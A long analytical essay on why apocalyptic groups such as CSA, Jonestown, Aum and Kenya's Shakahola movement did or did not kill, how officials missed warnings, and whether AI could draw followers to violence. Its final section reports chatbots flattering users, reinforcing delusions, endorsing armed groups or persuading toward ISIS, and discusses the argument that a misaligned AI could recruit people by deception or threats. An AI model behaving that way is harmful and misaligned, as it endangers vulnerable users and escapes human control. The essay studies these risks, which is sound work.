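Bromley and Melton credit negotiation with defusing the conflict before it reached a critical point. The settlement did disarm the church, but it came four years after the night in the shelters, so it cannot explain why nobody died then. Officials' actions in 1989 and 1990 probably mattered more. Agents arrested Hamilton in another state, far from the ranch. Officials took their disputes over fuel and building permits to court, and they did not storm the shelters while families were inside.

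### CSA's crimes and its larger plans

The Eighth Circuit appeals court ruling *United States of America, Appellee, v. James D. Ellison, Appellant* (1986) gives the most reliable account of the Covenant, the Sword and the Arm of the Lord (CSA). James Ellison founded the group in the mid-1970s as a religious retreat on a 224-acre farm in northern Arkansas. In 1978 he and its elders began preparing for civil war. Members followed Christian Identity and trained in a mock town they called "Silhouette City". The Encyclopedia of Arkansas' *Covenant, the Sword and the Arm of the Lord* puts active membership at just over 100 in 1982.

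Failed prophecies made this group more militant. In *Terror in the Name of God*, Stern describes how each time a predicted date for the apocalypse passed, the group revised its forecast, trained harder and acquired more powerful weapons. Kerry Noble, Ellison's second-in-command, told her, "You get tired of waiting for what you think God is planning."

The Ozark County Times' *Former CSA members detail crimes as Ellison and others go to trial* describes what members did and what they planned.

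| Crime or plan | Result |
|---|---|
| Burn the house of Ellison's sister, 1980 | House destroyed; the family collected $11,000 in insurance |
| Burn a church in Springfield, Missouri, with a mostly gay congregation, 1983 | Partly burned |
| Burn a Jewish community centre in Indiana, 1983 | Partly burned |
| Destroy the Murrah federal building in Oklahoma City, 1983 | Dropped after a home-made rocket launcher exploded in a test |
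| Rob a pawnshop in Texarkana, 1983 | Richard Snell, a member, murdered the owner |
| Blow up a natural gas pipeline, 1983 | The pipe did not break |
| Kill a judge, a prosecutor, an FBI agent and their families | The attackers' van crashed on the way |
| Bomb a church in Kansas City, June 1984 | Noble carried the bomb out again |
| No known plan: a traffic stop in Arkansas, June 1984 | Snell murdered the state trooper who had stopped him |
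| Poison the water of several large cities | Members had a drum of cyanide but never used it |

The arsons and murders are well established, since a jury convicted Ellison of racketeering over two of the fires and the state executed Snell for murder in 1995. The evidence for the larger plans is weaker, because much of it comes from Ellison and Noble, who testified against other white supremacists in 1988 in return for early release. The jury in that trial convicted none of the defendants. Noble also says that CSA's plan led to the choice of the Murrah building as a target in 1995, when Timothy McVeigh's bomb killed 168 people there, but this claim rests largely on his word.

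If the accounts of the plans are true, luck and incompetence prevented at least as many deaths as restraint did. Ellison had set out to murder three families when the van hit another vehicle on a snowy road. He told the others that God evidently didn't want them to do it that day. The cyanide might have failed too. According to the Pacific Institute's *Cult plans to poison US waters*, the group apparently had too little to contaminate even one city's water supply.

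CSA's earlier crimes also bound its members together, as Aum's did. The Eighth Circuit found that the two arsons had strengthened members' morale and commitment. Members' doubts did not always prevent violence. William Thomas, an elder, testified that Ellison had ordered him and another man to rob a bank. Thomas couldn't bring himself to do it, so they set fire to the Jewish centre instead.

### Why Noble took the bomb away

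By June 1984 Noble had fallen out with Ellison, who had taken a second wife but angrily refused to let Noble do the same. To win back Ellison's favour, Noble offered to start the war. He and another member drove to Kansas City with a silenced gun and a bomb in a briefcase, intending to shoot gay men in a park at midnight, but nobody came. The next morning they took the bomb to a church with a gay congregation.

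Noble says he sat down expecting to see an orgy. He saw people with their arms around each other, and when the music began they raised their hands in worship. He pictured the explosion killing them and thought, "They were no different than me." He left with the bomb, but he was still CSA's spokesman when police surrounded the farm ten months later.

Only Noble and perhaps his companion could know what he was thinking, and Noble has told the story as a reformed extremist with a book about his past. Still, the story is plausible, and he had little reason to lie about having intended mass murder. Like Linda Kasabian in Venice, he was away from his leader, and nobody with him was ready to start the attack. Meeting the intended victims also seems to have weakened his belief that they deserved to die. Such meetings do not always have this effect, since Snell had also met the pawnshop owner he shot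 at point-blank range.

### The siege of April 1985

On 15 April 1985 a neo-Nazi named David Tate killed a Missouri state trooper. An agent later testified that Tate had left CSA's farm that morning. On 19 April police and federal agents surrounded the farm with a warrant to arrest Ellison for weapons offences. Noble told reporters that Ellison would not surrender and that the group had decided to "take a stand", according to the Ozark County Times' *Hundreds of lawmen arrive at CSA compound near Pontiac and negotiations begin*. He first said about 65 people were inside, half of them children, and later said around 100.

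State police sergeant Gene Irby began the talks with Noble at the gate. Danny Coulson, commander of the FBI's Hostage Rescue Team, was the chief negotiator. According to Stern, Coulson told the group that a helicopter would level the place if anyone fired a shot. He also told Noble that CSA was the best-trained civilian paramilitary group in America and that the government sent his team only against the best. The threat gave CSA's leaders a reason to surrender, and the flattery made surrender less humiliating.

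The FBI also gave Ellison time to pray and let women and children leave. It brought in Robert Millar, a white supremacist preacher, to help persuade him. This was risky because Millar, by his own account, promised to fight beside Ellison if it came to that. Ellison first said God had told him not to surrender, but after three days he said God had ordered him to give himself up. A leader who claims direct revelation can use it to justify either backing down or ordering a fight.

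Noble and Coulson, who later became friends, explained the outcome together at a conference. *A review of millennial violence thwarted* (Collette, 1999) reports that they credited mutual respect, the absence of the press, and the decision to let the commander negotiate, since CSA's leaders would respect a commander more than a "mere negotiator". Coulson did not understand the group's beliefs but refused to ridicule them.

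Their point about the press is not quite right. Dozens of reporters stood at the gate on the first day, until police moved them three miles away, and Noble kept giving them news. The group also found it easier to accept respect from a commander who had several hundred officers with him. "We couldn't afford to fire a shot," Noble said afterwards. Having the commander negotiate may have helped because his threats and promises did not contradict each other, whereas those of the FBI's separate teams at Waco did. The stakes were also lower than at Waco, since the original charge against Ellison carried at most five years in prison and nobody had died at the farm.

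The Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1985) reported in early May that some members had returned after the surrender and vowed to rearm if the FBI kept their weapons. But Ellison received twenty years in prison and Noble five, and the group soon faded away.

### Comparison with the violent groups

| Condition | Church Universal and Triumphant | CSA | Groups that killed on a larger scale |
|---|---|---|---|
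| Doctrine | War was likely, but prayer might prevent it | Violence could hasten the end | Aum taught that killing could help the victim; the Branch Davidians mostly waited for God |
| Leadership | Prophet's authority shaken by a lawsuit | Many members left over Ellison's second marriage | Jones and Di Mambro lost trusted followers |
| Isolation | Staff on a remote ranch, but many members elsewhere | A remote farm | Jonestown was remote; Heaven's Gate rented a house in California |
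| Weapons | Rifles and an armoured vehicle | Machine guns, grenades, explosives, cyanide | Aum made nerve gas; Jonestown had about thirty guns |
| Official conduct | Arrests away from the ranch, then lawsuits | A siege with patient talks | A raid and siege at Waco; no confrontation in Heaven's Gate |

CSA and Jonestown both had apocalyptic beliefs, an insecure leader, a remote base and a store of weapons, but only Jonestown ended in mass killing. This combination therefore does not make that outcome inevitable. The size of the arsenal is an especially poor guide, since CSA had far more firepower than Jonestown, where poison caused most of the deaths.

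Doctrine probably helped prevent violence in Montana. Prophet taught that fallen angels could take human form to create war and chaos, a belief that could have been used to justify killing. But the church also preached nonviolence and told members to direct prayers against the "energies" of evil people, never to attack the people themselves. This would have discouraged members from starting a massacre. It might not have stopped them from shooting at agents who broke into a shelter, since the Branch Davidians' beliefs were also largely defensive.

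The church's explanation for its failed prophecy probably helped prevent violence too. Prophet's followers could believe that their prayers had saved the world, which gave them a reason to keep praying. Ellison revised his forecasts as well, but CSA's members concluded that God might need their help to start Armageddon. Disappointed members of Prophet's church could also leave, and a third of them did, whereas members who complained to the leaders of the Ugandan movement disappeared.

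CSA's doctrine encouraged attacks, so it can't explain the group's restraint. Noble's doubts stopped one bombing, if his account is accurate, and accidents stopped other attacks. The strongest evidence for negotiation comes from the siege, because Ellison changed his decision during the talks. Overwhelming force may have been just as important, and nobody can separate its effect from that of the talks.

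### Why restraint is hard to document

Noble's decision left investigators nothing to examine because the church was still standing, whereas a massacre leaves bodies, weapons and survivors, and usually leads to an official inquiry. Courts had reason to establish who set CSA's fires but much less reason to establish why someone had called off an attack. Similar groups may have armed themselves and then given up without any record of it. These two became known partly because agents made arrests and found guns.

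Much of the evidence about motives comes from insiders, who may remember themselves as more peaceful, or closer to disaster, than they were. Erin Prophet says members in Montana never used their weapons. But no one tried to enter their shelters by force, so it is impossible to know what they would have done.

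## Warning signs that authorities missed or misread

Arrests helped draw public attention to the armed groups in Montana and Arkansas before either committed a massacre. In Kenya, police arrested the preacher Paul Mackenzie three times, but he still led hundreds of people into Shakahola forest to starve. In a 2023 inquiry, the Kenyan Senate counted 429 deaths, including that of a suspect in custody.

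### Court cases before the deaths

Mackenzie was a taxi driver in the coastal town of Malindi when he founded the Good News International Church in 2003. He openly taught his followers to reject schools, hospitals and the government's authority, and called a new national identity number a sign of the Antichrist. He had a television station, and according to KNCHR, Kenya's national human rights commission, his YouTube channel carried 677 videos.

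| Year | Case | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Mackenzie ran an unregistered school | He pleaded guilty and paid a fine of about $200 |
| 2017 | Charges of radicalisation and of keeping children out of school | A court acquitted him |
| 2017 | Protection of 43 children found at the church | A court returned them to their families after counselling and medical care |
| 2019 | Charges of inciting disobedience and distributing unapproved films | He got bail; the case was unfinished in 2023 |
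| 2019 | A follower neglected his three sick children | A court found him guilty, then discharged him |

Prosecutors told the Senate inquiry that most witnesses against Mackenzie had refused to testify and that the others had supported him. It is unclear how weak the radicalisation case was, because the Senate cites the section of Kenyan law for acquittals after a court hears both sides, while KNCHR cites the one for cases too weak to need a defence.

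The neglect case should have worried officials most. The children had tuberculosis and malnutrition, and their mother, a nurse, had died of tuberculosis at home because the church forbade her to seek treatment. The church's teaching had contributed to a death at least three years before anyone found the graves.

### The settlement in the forest

After repeated trouble with police and neighbours, Mackenzie closed his church in 2019 and moved to about 800 acres of ranch land, some 16 kilometres from the nearest village. He offered followers plots there for as little as 2,000 shillings an acre, roughly $20. Many more people came during the pandemic. Local people knew Mackenzie and disliked his teaching, so most of those who came were from distant parts of Kenya. Their relatives were therefore far away when they disappeared. Followers also destroyed their identity papers and took new names.

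Some relatives raised the alarm early. A man in Vihiga County, in western Kenya, told a local official in 2021 that his son was keeping his five children out of school because the world was ending. The authorities arrested the son, sent the children back to school and put him on probation. He then fled with his wife and children. Officials had treated the grandfather's report only as a school attendance problem.

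Mackenzie taught that the world would end in August 2023 and that his followers should fast to death before then to meet Jesus. Children were to die first, then women, then men, who had to stay alive long enough to bury the others. Mackenzie and his family would die last. As at Jonestown, parents had already lost their children when their own turn came. Armed guards, who did not have to fast, strangled or beat to death people who resisted or tried to escape.

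### The delay in 2023

In November 2022 a former follower wrote on social media about what was happening in the forest. According to KNCHR, Mackenzie complained to the police that the post had put his life in danger, and they reprimanded the page's administrators for defamation. The county security committee had also summoned him that year and warned him about his teaching. He replied that he was now a farmer and no longer preached.

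In March 2023 Francis Wanje, a teacher from Mombasa, went looking for his daughter, her husband and their three children. Police told him the forest was too dangerous. He went in anyway on 17 March with a human rights worker and found one grandson alive, starving and tied to a tree. The boy showed them the graves of his siblings, who had died in the previous two days.

A court ordered an exhumation on 21 March. Officers set out with Wanje the next day but, according to local rights groups, left him in the forest after receiving a phone call. Police arrested Mackenzie that same day and released him a day later on bail of 10,000 shillings (about $75). Nobody carried out the exhumation order until 14 April, when the county police commander sent a different team, which discovered the scale of the deaths. The number of people who died in the four weeks after Wanje found his grandson is unknown.

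Only one side has described the phone call, and the Senate never established who made it. The officers involved ignored the Senate's summonses, and the interior minister asked to answer on their behalf. The delay is much better documented, because the court order is dated.

### What the inquiries and courts decided

The Senate concluded that the courts had failed to deter Mackenzie and that the security committee had known about his activities without acting. It named eleven officers for punishment and objected that the government had only transferred them. KNCHR accused the local security team of "gross abdication of duty". In August 2024 the national ombudsman also found that officials had ignored many warnings, according to Kenyans.co.ke's *Ombudsman Exposes Police Failures in Deadly Shakahola Tragedy*. The Standard's *Report reveals how State officials failed to stop Shakahola massacre*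 describes one official who questioned Mackenzie about detaining children but did not follow up. President William Ruto accepted responsibility for the state's failure in 2023. Two years later the interior minister, Kipchumba Murkomen, still would not say whether any individual was to blame, Mwananchi reported.

On 19 October 2026, a court in Mombasa convicted Mackenzie and 28 others of murdering 191 people, all but one of them children. allAfrica's *Kenya* (2026) reports that 183 of the victims had starved and that eight children had died from direct violence such as strangulation. On 6 November, Justice Diana Kavedza sentenced Mackenzie to 200 years in prison. She refused the death penalty partly because some of the convicted saw death as a way to heaven, so executing them might not deter anyone. She also hoped that prisoners might eventually reveal where missing children lay.

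On 27 November another court convicted Mackenzie of manslaughter over the deaths of 123 adults. It also convicted 29 others, including his wife, and acquitted 60. allAfrica's *Kenyan Starvation Cult Leader Convicted Over Further 123 Deaths* (2026) quotes a defence lawyer as saying that appeals against the murder convictions are under way. Another defence lawyer said Mackenzie would appeal the manslaughter verdict after sentencing, and prosecutors intend to appeal the acquittals. The defence asked why one man should answer for "the individual choices of others". The magistrate answered that Mackenzie had told people to fast to death and had decided the order in which they would die.

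### What officials knew before Jonestown

American officials received a far more explicit warning about Jonestown than Kenyan police had about Shakahola before Wanje's visit. When Deborah Layton left the Peoples Temple in May 1978, she told the American consul in Guyana, Richard McCoy, about the suicide rehearsals. In June she repeated this in a sworn statement whose title referred to the threat of mass suicide. The State Department received a copy, and the *San Francisco Chronicle* reported her account.

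That same month the American ambassador, John Burke, cabled Washington for permission to ask Guyana to control the settlement more closely. He did not mention Layton or the rehearsals. The State Department refused because such a request might look like interference. Burke did not press the point, and nobody in Washington asked what had prompted him. Layton's warning and Burke's request were each fairly easy to dismiss alone, and officials never considered them together.

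### What officials knew before the Tokyo attack

Japanese police had a lead on Aum Shinrikyo from the start of the Sakamoto case. When the lawyer Tsutsumi Sakamoto and his family vanished in November 1989, relatives found an Aum badge in their home, but police treated the disappearance for some time as possibly voluntary. In February 1990 Kazuaki Okazaki, one of the killers, anonymously sent police a map showing where the Sakamotos' baby was buried. They searched the area but missed the grave, and did not find the body until 1995.

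In the summer of 1993, residents of Kameido, in eastern Tokyo, complained of a foul smell from an Aum building. Aum refused to let officials inspect it, so the officials collected samples outside. Nobody tested the samples for anthrax until after the subway attack of March 1995. Later tests identified a vaccine strain, which explains why no one was known to have fallen ill. Testing the samples at the time would have revealed the biological programme almost two years before the attack, but officials were investigating a smell and had little reason to suspect a weapon.

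After the Matsumoto gas attack of June 1994, police wrongly suspected Yoshiyuki Kono, a resident who had called for help and whose wife was in a coma from the gas. They searched his house and found chemicals, but none that could account for the sarin, and newspapers treated him as the likely culprit. His innocence was generally accepted only after the Tokyo attack.

People living near Aum's main compound complained of fumes in July 1994, and police tests of the soil that autumn found traces left by sarin. By early 1995 officials had interpreted the signs correctly, but they acted too slowly. Police were still preparing a raid when Aum, which expected it, attacked first.

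### Why the warnings failed

Officials often distrusted the people who warned them. The Concerned Relatives were suing the Peoples Temple and fighting over a child, and they exaggerated its store of weapons, so diplomats could see the matter as a feud. Sakamoto's law firm had clashed with the local police over an illegal wiretap. In Kenya, police accepted Mackenzie's claim that his critic was defaming him. These informants had grievances, but people without one seldom know much about a closed group. Officials would have done better to check specific claims, which in Wanje's case took one trip into the forest.

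Respect for religious freedom also made officials cautious. American diplomats did not want to appear to be harassing a church. In Japan, where the government had persecuted religions before 1945, Aum's registration as a religious organisation gave it some protection. Kenya's attorney general drafted stricter rules for religious societies in 2015 and dropped them after fierce opposition. Such caution is reasonable because most unpopular churches are harmless, but it did not justify ignoring reports of starving children or a missing family, which needed investigation whatever the suspects believed.

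Divided jurisdiction was most damaging in Japan. Separate prefectural forces handled the Sakamoto disappearance, the Matsumoto attack and the area around Aum's compound. The Tokyo police had no strong case of their own until February 1995, when Aum members kidnapped a man in the city. At Jonestown, American officials had a duty to protect their citizens but no police powers in Guyana, and the Guyanese government had little presence in the area. Mackenzie's followers came from several counties, so a family might report a disappearance hundreds of kilometres from the forest.

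Visits could mislead officials as well as inform them. American consular officers went to Jonestown four times between August 1977 and November 1978, the last time eleven days before the deaths. The Temple knew they were coming, and Jones coached residents on what to say. The officers took some people aside and offered to help them leave, but nobody accepted. This was reasonable evidence that no one was physically restrained but little evidence that people felt free, because residents had to go on living there after the officers left, and accepting an offer to leave at once might have meant abandoning a child or parent.

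The authorities' best excuse for not acting is that they had no legal grounds, but it fits some cases better than others. Japan had no specific law against making sarin until April 1995. Before Ryan's visit, American officials had no proof of a crime at Jonestown that they could prosecute. Kenya, however, had laws against most of what Mackenzie was doing and had used several of them. Amnesty Kenya has therefore urged the state to apply existing criminal law and see such trials through. The Senate proposed a new law on religious organisations, and Christianity Today (2024) reports that a task force later recommended further regulation. Registration alone would not have stopped Mackenzie, whose church had been registered since 2010.

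These failures look more obvious now than they did at the time, because investigators already know about the graves when they look for the complaints that pointed to them. Kenya has about 40,000 registered religious societies, and officials also receive complaints about preachers who never kill anyone.

### False alarms

The FBI's *Project Megiddo*, a report sent to police forces in late 1999, looked for danger mainly in beliefs. It assessed the risk that extremists would turn violent around the year 2000, and it covered white supremacists, militias, Black Hebrew Israelites and apocalyptic "cults". The FBI admitted in the report that it had few indications of specific threats, and the new year passed without the violence it had considered.

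Scholars of religion objected that the report grouped very different movements together and relied on a stereotype of cults. It attributed the potential for violence in Bible-based cults almost entirely to the leader's whims and gave little weight to the effect of police conduct. Conservative Christians feared that officers would become suspicious of anyone who expected the Second Coming.

The FBI's concern had some basis. In December 1999, agents arrested two militia members in California over a plan to blow up a propane storage site. It was an ordinary criminal case, with suspects and a target, and did not depend on a theory about the millennium. The deadliest millennial case of the period occurred in Uganda in March 2000, far from the groups the FBI was assessing.

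Authorities also acted against some groups before any violence occurred. In January 1998 Spanish police detained a German psychologist and her followers in Tenerife, saying they had prevented a mass suicide, but no court ever established that one was planned. A year later Israel deported members of an American group called the Concerned Christians, whom police accused of planning violence in Jerusalem. They denied it and harmed nobody. Deporting them could have prevented an attack, but that could be said of breaking up any group before it did anything.

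Two removals of children from the Twelve Tribes, a religious movement, had different outcomes mainly because the evidence differed. In 1984 Vermont police took 112 children from the movement's community at Island Pond because of reports of beatings. A judge sent them home the same day because the state had no evidence about individual children. In 2013 German authorities removed about 40 children after a reporter filmed adults caning them, and the European Court of Human Rights later upheld the removals it considered.

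### When intervention is worth the risk

If officials act on weaker evidence, they will miss fewer violent groups and disrupt more peaceful ones. How much evidence they need depends on what they intend to do. Let *p* be the chance that a group is heading for violence, *B* the harm that a step would prevent if it is, and *C* the harm that the step would cause if it isn't. The step is worth taking when

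p × B > (1 − p) × C, or p > C ÷ (B + C)

If a visit by a social worker would cause 1 unit of harm to a peaceful group and prevent 99 in a violent one, it is worth making when the chance of violence is above 1 percent. A raid that would cause 20 units of harm and prevent 80 needs a chance above 20 percent. With these invented numbers, the earlier estimate of 6 percent for groups that fit the profile of violent ones would justify the visit but not the raid. Raids can also provoke deaths, as the one at Waco did, which reduces the harm they prevent (*B*) and raises the threshold. Companies that monitor chatbot conversations for rare threats face a similar choice.

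The formula also leaves out what officials learn by investigating. An unannounced visit, a soil test or a private interview may change the estimate, so it can be worth more than the harm it directly prevents. By 17 March 2023 the Kenyan police no longer had a difficult trade-off, because a rescued child could lead them to two graves.

### Who supplies the information

Officials who know little about a group usually ask someone who claims to know more. Eileen Barker distinguishes five types of cult-watching groups, which select information according to their aims.

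| Type | Main concern | What it tends to leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Cult-awareness groups, often with relatives and former members | Harm to members and families | Ordinary life in the movement and contented members |
| Counter-cult groups, mostly Christian | False doctrine | Conduct that has nothing to do with doctrine |
| Research-oriented groups | Accurate description and comparison | Urgent or hidden harm that researchers have not seen |
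| Human-rights groups | Discrimination against minorities | Abuses that the movement itself commits |
| Cult-defender groups | Unfair attacks on new religions | Evidence against the movements they defend |

Barker finds that awareness groups and defenders of high-demand groups are both selective with evidence. Awareness groups may collect true stories of abuse and present them as typical, while defenders may collect true stories of persecution and ignore the abuse. Either selection can mislead the police.

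Barker favours research that compares new religions with other groups, so that officials can tell whether a problem is unusual. But she founded Inform, a research-oriented group, so she is also judging her own approach. Comparison can show that most apocalyptic churches are peaceful, but knowing that would not have helped officials in Malindi in 2023. The useful information there came from a grandfather, a former follower and local human rights workers, who knew where to look even though they had no general theory of cults.

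## Whether an AI could bring followers to violence or technical work

Relatives and former followers gave the clearest warnings about Shakahola and Jonestown because they knew people inside. Someone who becomes devoted to a chatbot may do so alone at home, with no fellow followers who could leave and raise the alarm. Paul Ash of the Christchurch Call Foundation, which works against violent extremism online, similarly says in GZERO Media's *How AI is changing violent extremism and radicalization* (2026) that private conversations with AI have fewer checks than other platforms.

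More than a billion people use AI, but there appears to be no public case of a group committing violence under an AI's direction. The closest evidence comes from a loose mystical movement among chatbot users and from deaths and attacks that each involved one person and a chatbot. Researchers have also tested how chatbots respond to simulated extremists.

### Spiralism

In the spring of 2025, people began announcing on Reddit that they had "awakened" a chatbot. Adele Lopez, a writer on the online forum LessWrong, looked through hundreds of these accounts and described what they had in common in *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (2025). Almost all the cases seemed to start with ChatGPT, probably with GPT-4o, which OpenAI had released in May 2024. Lopez found almost no cases before January 2025 and a sudden increase at the start of April. The dates fit a 27 March update to GPT-4o better than the excessively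 flattering version from late April that many people blamed.

In these cases the chatbot took on a persona, a lasting character that claimed to be conscious, and wrote at length about spirals, awakening and the unity of AI minds. Lopez calls this "Spiralism", a quasi-religious ideology that seems to have come largely from the chatbots. Users posted manifestos their chatbots had written, set up online communities and campaigned for AI rights. They also shared short texts meant to bring out similar personas in other people's chatbots. According to CivAI's *Parasitic AI*, a project of this sort followed in about 30 percent of cases. Some users eventually posted almost nothing they had written themselves.

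Lopez thought people were most at risk if they used psychedelics or a lot of cannabis, had a mental illness or brain injury, or were interested in mysticism, though the cases also included successful software developers. These are impressions from public posts, with no comparison group of people who talked to the same chatbot and were unaffected. Lists of warning signs drawn only from violent groups have the same weakness.

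Spiralism had a small following relative to the number of people using ChatGPT. Lopez had recorded 115 cases and guessed that the true number was between 2,000 and the tens of thousands, with slower growth after August 2025. ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users at that time, so even 50,000 followers would have been fewer than one in 10,000. Still, 2,000 followers would be a lot for a new religion, since the Solar Temple never had more than 442 members. But Spiralism had no membership, no common funds and no one who could expel anybody, so it was hardly a high-demand group.

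It wasn't violent either. Some personas produced plans to replace present civilisation, which Lopez found "very silly". One reader, an AI rights campaigner, pointed out that the personas favoured friendship and nonviolence, and said communities that pushed people towards more dangerous ideas would be much more worrying. The harm Lopez describes is mainly to the users, whose false beliefs the chatbot reinforced. Lopez says the effects ranged from preventing suicide to causing it.

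Readers disagreed about how much of this came from the chatbots. Lopez compares the harmful personas to parasites, which can exploit a host without intending to. One reader objected that the users might have been misguided altruists, trying to help what they took to be fellow conscious beings. Another thought the chatbot amplified ideas the user already had. Lopez replied that the chatbots had also encouraged users' sense of their own importance. *Persona Parasitology* later examined what the parasite comparison would predict.

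The mirror theory explains why a few personas opposed Spiralism, apparently because their users did. It explains less well why so many strangers ended up with the same spirals and symbols, though using the same model and reading each other's posts may be part of the reason. Neither theory requires the chatbot to have planned anything.

### Deaths and attacks involving one person

Several families have sued AI companies over the deaths of relatives. In 2024 Megan Garcia, a Florida mother, alleged that a Character.AI companion chatbot had contributed to the suicide of her fourteen-year-old son. In August 2025 Matthew and Maria Raine alleged that ChatGPT had encouraged their sixteen-year-old son, Adam, to kill himself. OpenAI denied responsibility and said that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times.

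Another lawsuit concerns Stein-Erik Soelberg, a Connecticut man who killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in August 2025. Her estate alleges that ChatGPT had strengthened his delusion that she was part of a conspiracy against him. If that is true, the chatbot confirmed a frightened person's belief that someone was an enemy, as Jones and Asahara did. The allegations in these lawsuits come from grieving families, who usually see only part of what led to a death.

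In other cases the attacker mostly used the chatbot as a tool. The security association ASIS lists the case of a man who asked ChatGPT about explosives before blowing up a Tesla Cybertruck in Las Vegas in January 2025. It also describes a sixteen-year-old in Finland who worked on a manifesto and plan with a chatbot for months before stabbing three girls at school. After a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, in February 2026, the family of a critically wounded child sued OpenAI over ChatGPT's alleged part in it. Tech Against Terrorism (2026), an organisation that studies terrorists' use of the internet, has counted more than 30 public cases in which AI was an "operational assistant", and links them to more than 70 deaths. Many of the attackers might have gone ahead without AI, so the count does not show that AI caused those deaths.

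The case that comes closest to a chatbot encouraging violence dates from Christmas Day 2021, when Jaswant Singh Chail entered the grounds of Windsor Castle with a crossbow, intending to kill Queen Elizabeth II. He had told a companion chatbot on the Replika app that he was an assassin, and it had replied approvingly. But Chail had been thinking about the killing before he began using the app, so the chatbot did not give him the idea. The subject has since become a concern for governments. *Could Chatbots Seduce Us into Extremism?* (Allen, 2025) notes that Jonathan Hall KC, who reviews terrorism law for the British government, made AI the theme of his annual report in July 2025.

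### Tests with simulated extremists

Most safety tests ask whether a chatbot will help someone who already wants to commit an attack. The Christchurch Call Foundation's Elevate benchmark, which it presented in November 2026, looks at an earlier stage, when a person's motivation is still developing. The foundation tested 11 chatbots. Mackenzie Rice, who led the work, explained the design in an interview with Jankowicz (2026), in *Can AI Chatbots Push Someone Toward Violence?*

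Elevate has two kinds of conversation. In one, the simulated user is looking for information, and the chatbot should recognise a risk and refuse to answer, or answer only in part. In the other, the user has a grievance, and the chatbot should respond without making the user's views more extreme. The most basic requirement, which the foundation worked out with governments, companies and researchers, is that a chatbot must never introduce or endorse extreme ideas.

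The simulated users' messages imitate those of people vulnerable to radicalisation. Windeler and Rice say in *Can AI Chatbots Safely Navigate Conversations Involving Radicalization to Violence?* that a panel including people who work with former extremists checked whether the messages were realistic. The conversations are long because safeguards tend to weaken and flattery tends to increase as a conversation goes on. A chatbot fails a scenario if most of the judges fail it. Rice did not require a unanimous verdict, because even experts disagree about when venting becomes dangerous.

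A benchmark like this measures what a chatbot writes, which a company can change. It cannot measure whether a real person would have become violent, because the simulated user has no family, job or weapon and cannot stop believing.

Other tests have produced worrying results. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue's *Radicalisation in closed loops* (2026) reports on 180 test conversations with ten systems, which produced 1,800 pairs of prompts and replies. *Inside the Chatbot Extremism Loop* quotes two of them. Arya, a chatbot from the far-right platform Gab, brought up organised armed action itself, recommending buying guns and forming "a patrol group of trusted White men". Nomi, a companion chatbot, gradually adopted the opinion of a user who blamed feminism for harming men, and after ten exchanges it promised to stop defending feminism.

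Arya's reply came closer than any other in these studies to proposing an armed group, although the user was a researcher and no group was formed. The company behind Arya also has strong political views, so the reply is better evidence of what people can build than of what ordinary chatbots do.

*Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics*, from the research organisation FAR.AI, tested whether leading models would try to persuade someone of something dangerous when asked to. Many did, and Google's Gemini tried to talk a user into joining ISIS. Chatbots can also change people's political opinions in experiments. But changing an answer on a questionnaire is far easier than getting someone to leave home or kill, and most people who hold extreme opinions never act on them.

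### The argument that an AI could recruit allies

Some writers on AI risk worry about more deliberate recruitment by a misaligned AI, meaning one that pursues goals its developers did not intend. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* (2014) that a sufficiently capable AI could persuade people to support it. Holden Karnofsky, in *AI Could Defeat All of Us Combined* (2022), described how a large population of AIs might overpower humanity. Because the AIs would begin without bodies or legal rights, he expected them to recruit people through deception, threats, or honest promises of good treatment later.

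The AI in this argument would need a following less than Asahara did, because people could help it without being devoted to it. Some of the people in Karnofsky's account would help because of a threat or a bargain, and Eliezer Yudkowsky suggested in 2008 that an AI might get physical work done by someone who didn't know what it was for.

The AI would, however, need a goal that lasted from one conversation to the next, and the ability to plan around people trying to stop it. Spiralism is weak evidence of either. The personas' themes recurred, and many of the manifestos were explicitly intended to influence how companies trained later models, but Lopez couldn't tell whether the personas shared a coherent ideology or only a style. The takeover plans from 2025 were unrealistic, but newer models are much more capable, so those plans are weak evidence of what a misaligned AI could do now.

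A simpler danger is that a human leader could use AI to help run a violent group. The Zizians, many of whom had met through a community worried about AI, didn't need an AI to direct them, but a future leader like Asahara might find one useful.

### How the conditions from the human cases would apply

No AI has had a violent following, so the comparisons in this table are inferences from the human cases.

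| Condition | Would an AI meet it? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Doctrine that permits killing | More easily to write, less easily to share | It can produce endless teaching, but each user may get a different version |
| Isolation | Differently | The conversation is private, but the user still lives among other people |
| Complicity in earlier crimes | Less easily | A lone user has no accomplices |
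| Trusted inner circle | Less easily | Users seldom meet or depend on one another |
| Skilled members | Differently | It has technical knowledge but no hands |
| Divided tasks | More easily | People can do small jobs without knowing the purpose |
| Threatened leader | Differently | It does not age, but a company can withdraw it |

### Doctrine without a congregation

A chatbot can write scripture faster than any prophet and adapt it to what each reader already believes. That might make a doctrine more persuasive to one person, but it would hinder a group, because members who each received a different version might not even agree on who the enemy was. Aum's members all learned the same teaching about poa from Asahara, so a doctor and an engineer who had never discussed murder could both understand why he wanted a man dead.

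A doctrine of killing also needs someone whose word followers accept as proof, as Asahara's followers accepted his. Some Spiralists treated their chatbots as awakened beings, so a user could conceivably give a chatbot this authority. But anyone who has used a chatbot for long has probably seen it make a silly mistake and apologise. The problem Dawson describes, of maintaining a leader's persona, would be harder for a chatbot because people also use it for everyday tasks such as planning dinner.

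### Isolation in a crowded house

Unlike Jones, a chatbot cannot cut people off from the news or keep their passports. Its user can put the phone down, go to work and ask a sister what she thinks. Even Jones's orders had less force among his followers in Georgetown, who were away from him, and a chatbot's instructions would always have this weakness because no crowd or armed guard would be there to enforce them.

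On the other hand, a chatbot is available at any hour and can keep discussing the same subject indefinitely. Connah's distinction between real and perceived pressure matters here because a chatbot could confirm a person's existing feeling of persecution for hours each day without anyone else hearing it. The Soelberg lawsuit alleges something like this. The people around such a user might notice that he had become withdrawn, but they would know much less than Wanje knew about Mackenzie's church before he went to the forest.

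Even rare effects matter when chatbots have so many users. If conversations with chatbots tipped one user in ten million into violence, a billion users would include 100 people who became violent. They would be scattered across many countries and mostly have different grievances, so the most likely result would be separate attacks, more like the Finnish stabbing than Jonestown. Societies would still have good reason to worry about 100 such attacks.

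### Complicity and the missing inner circle

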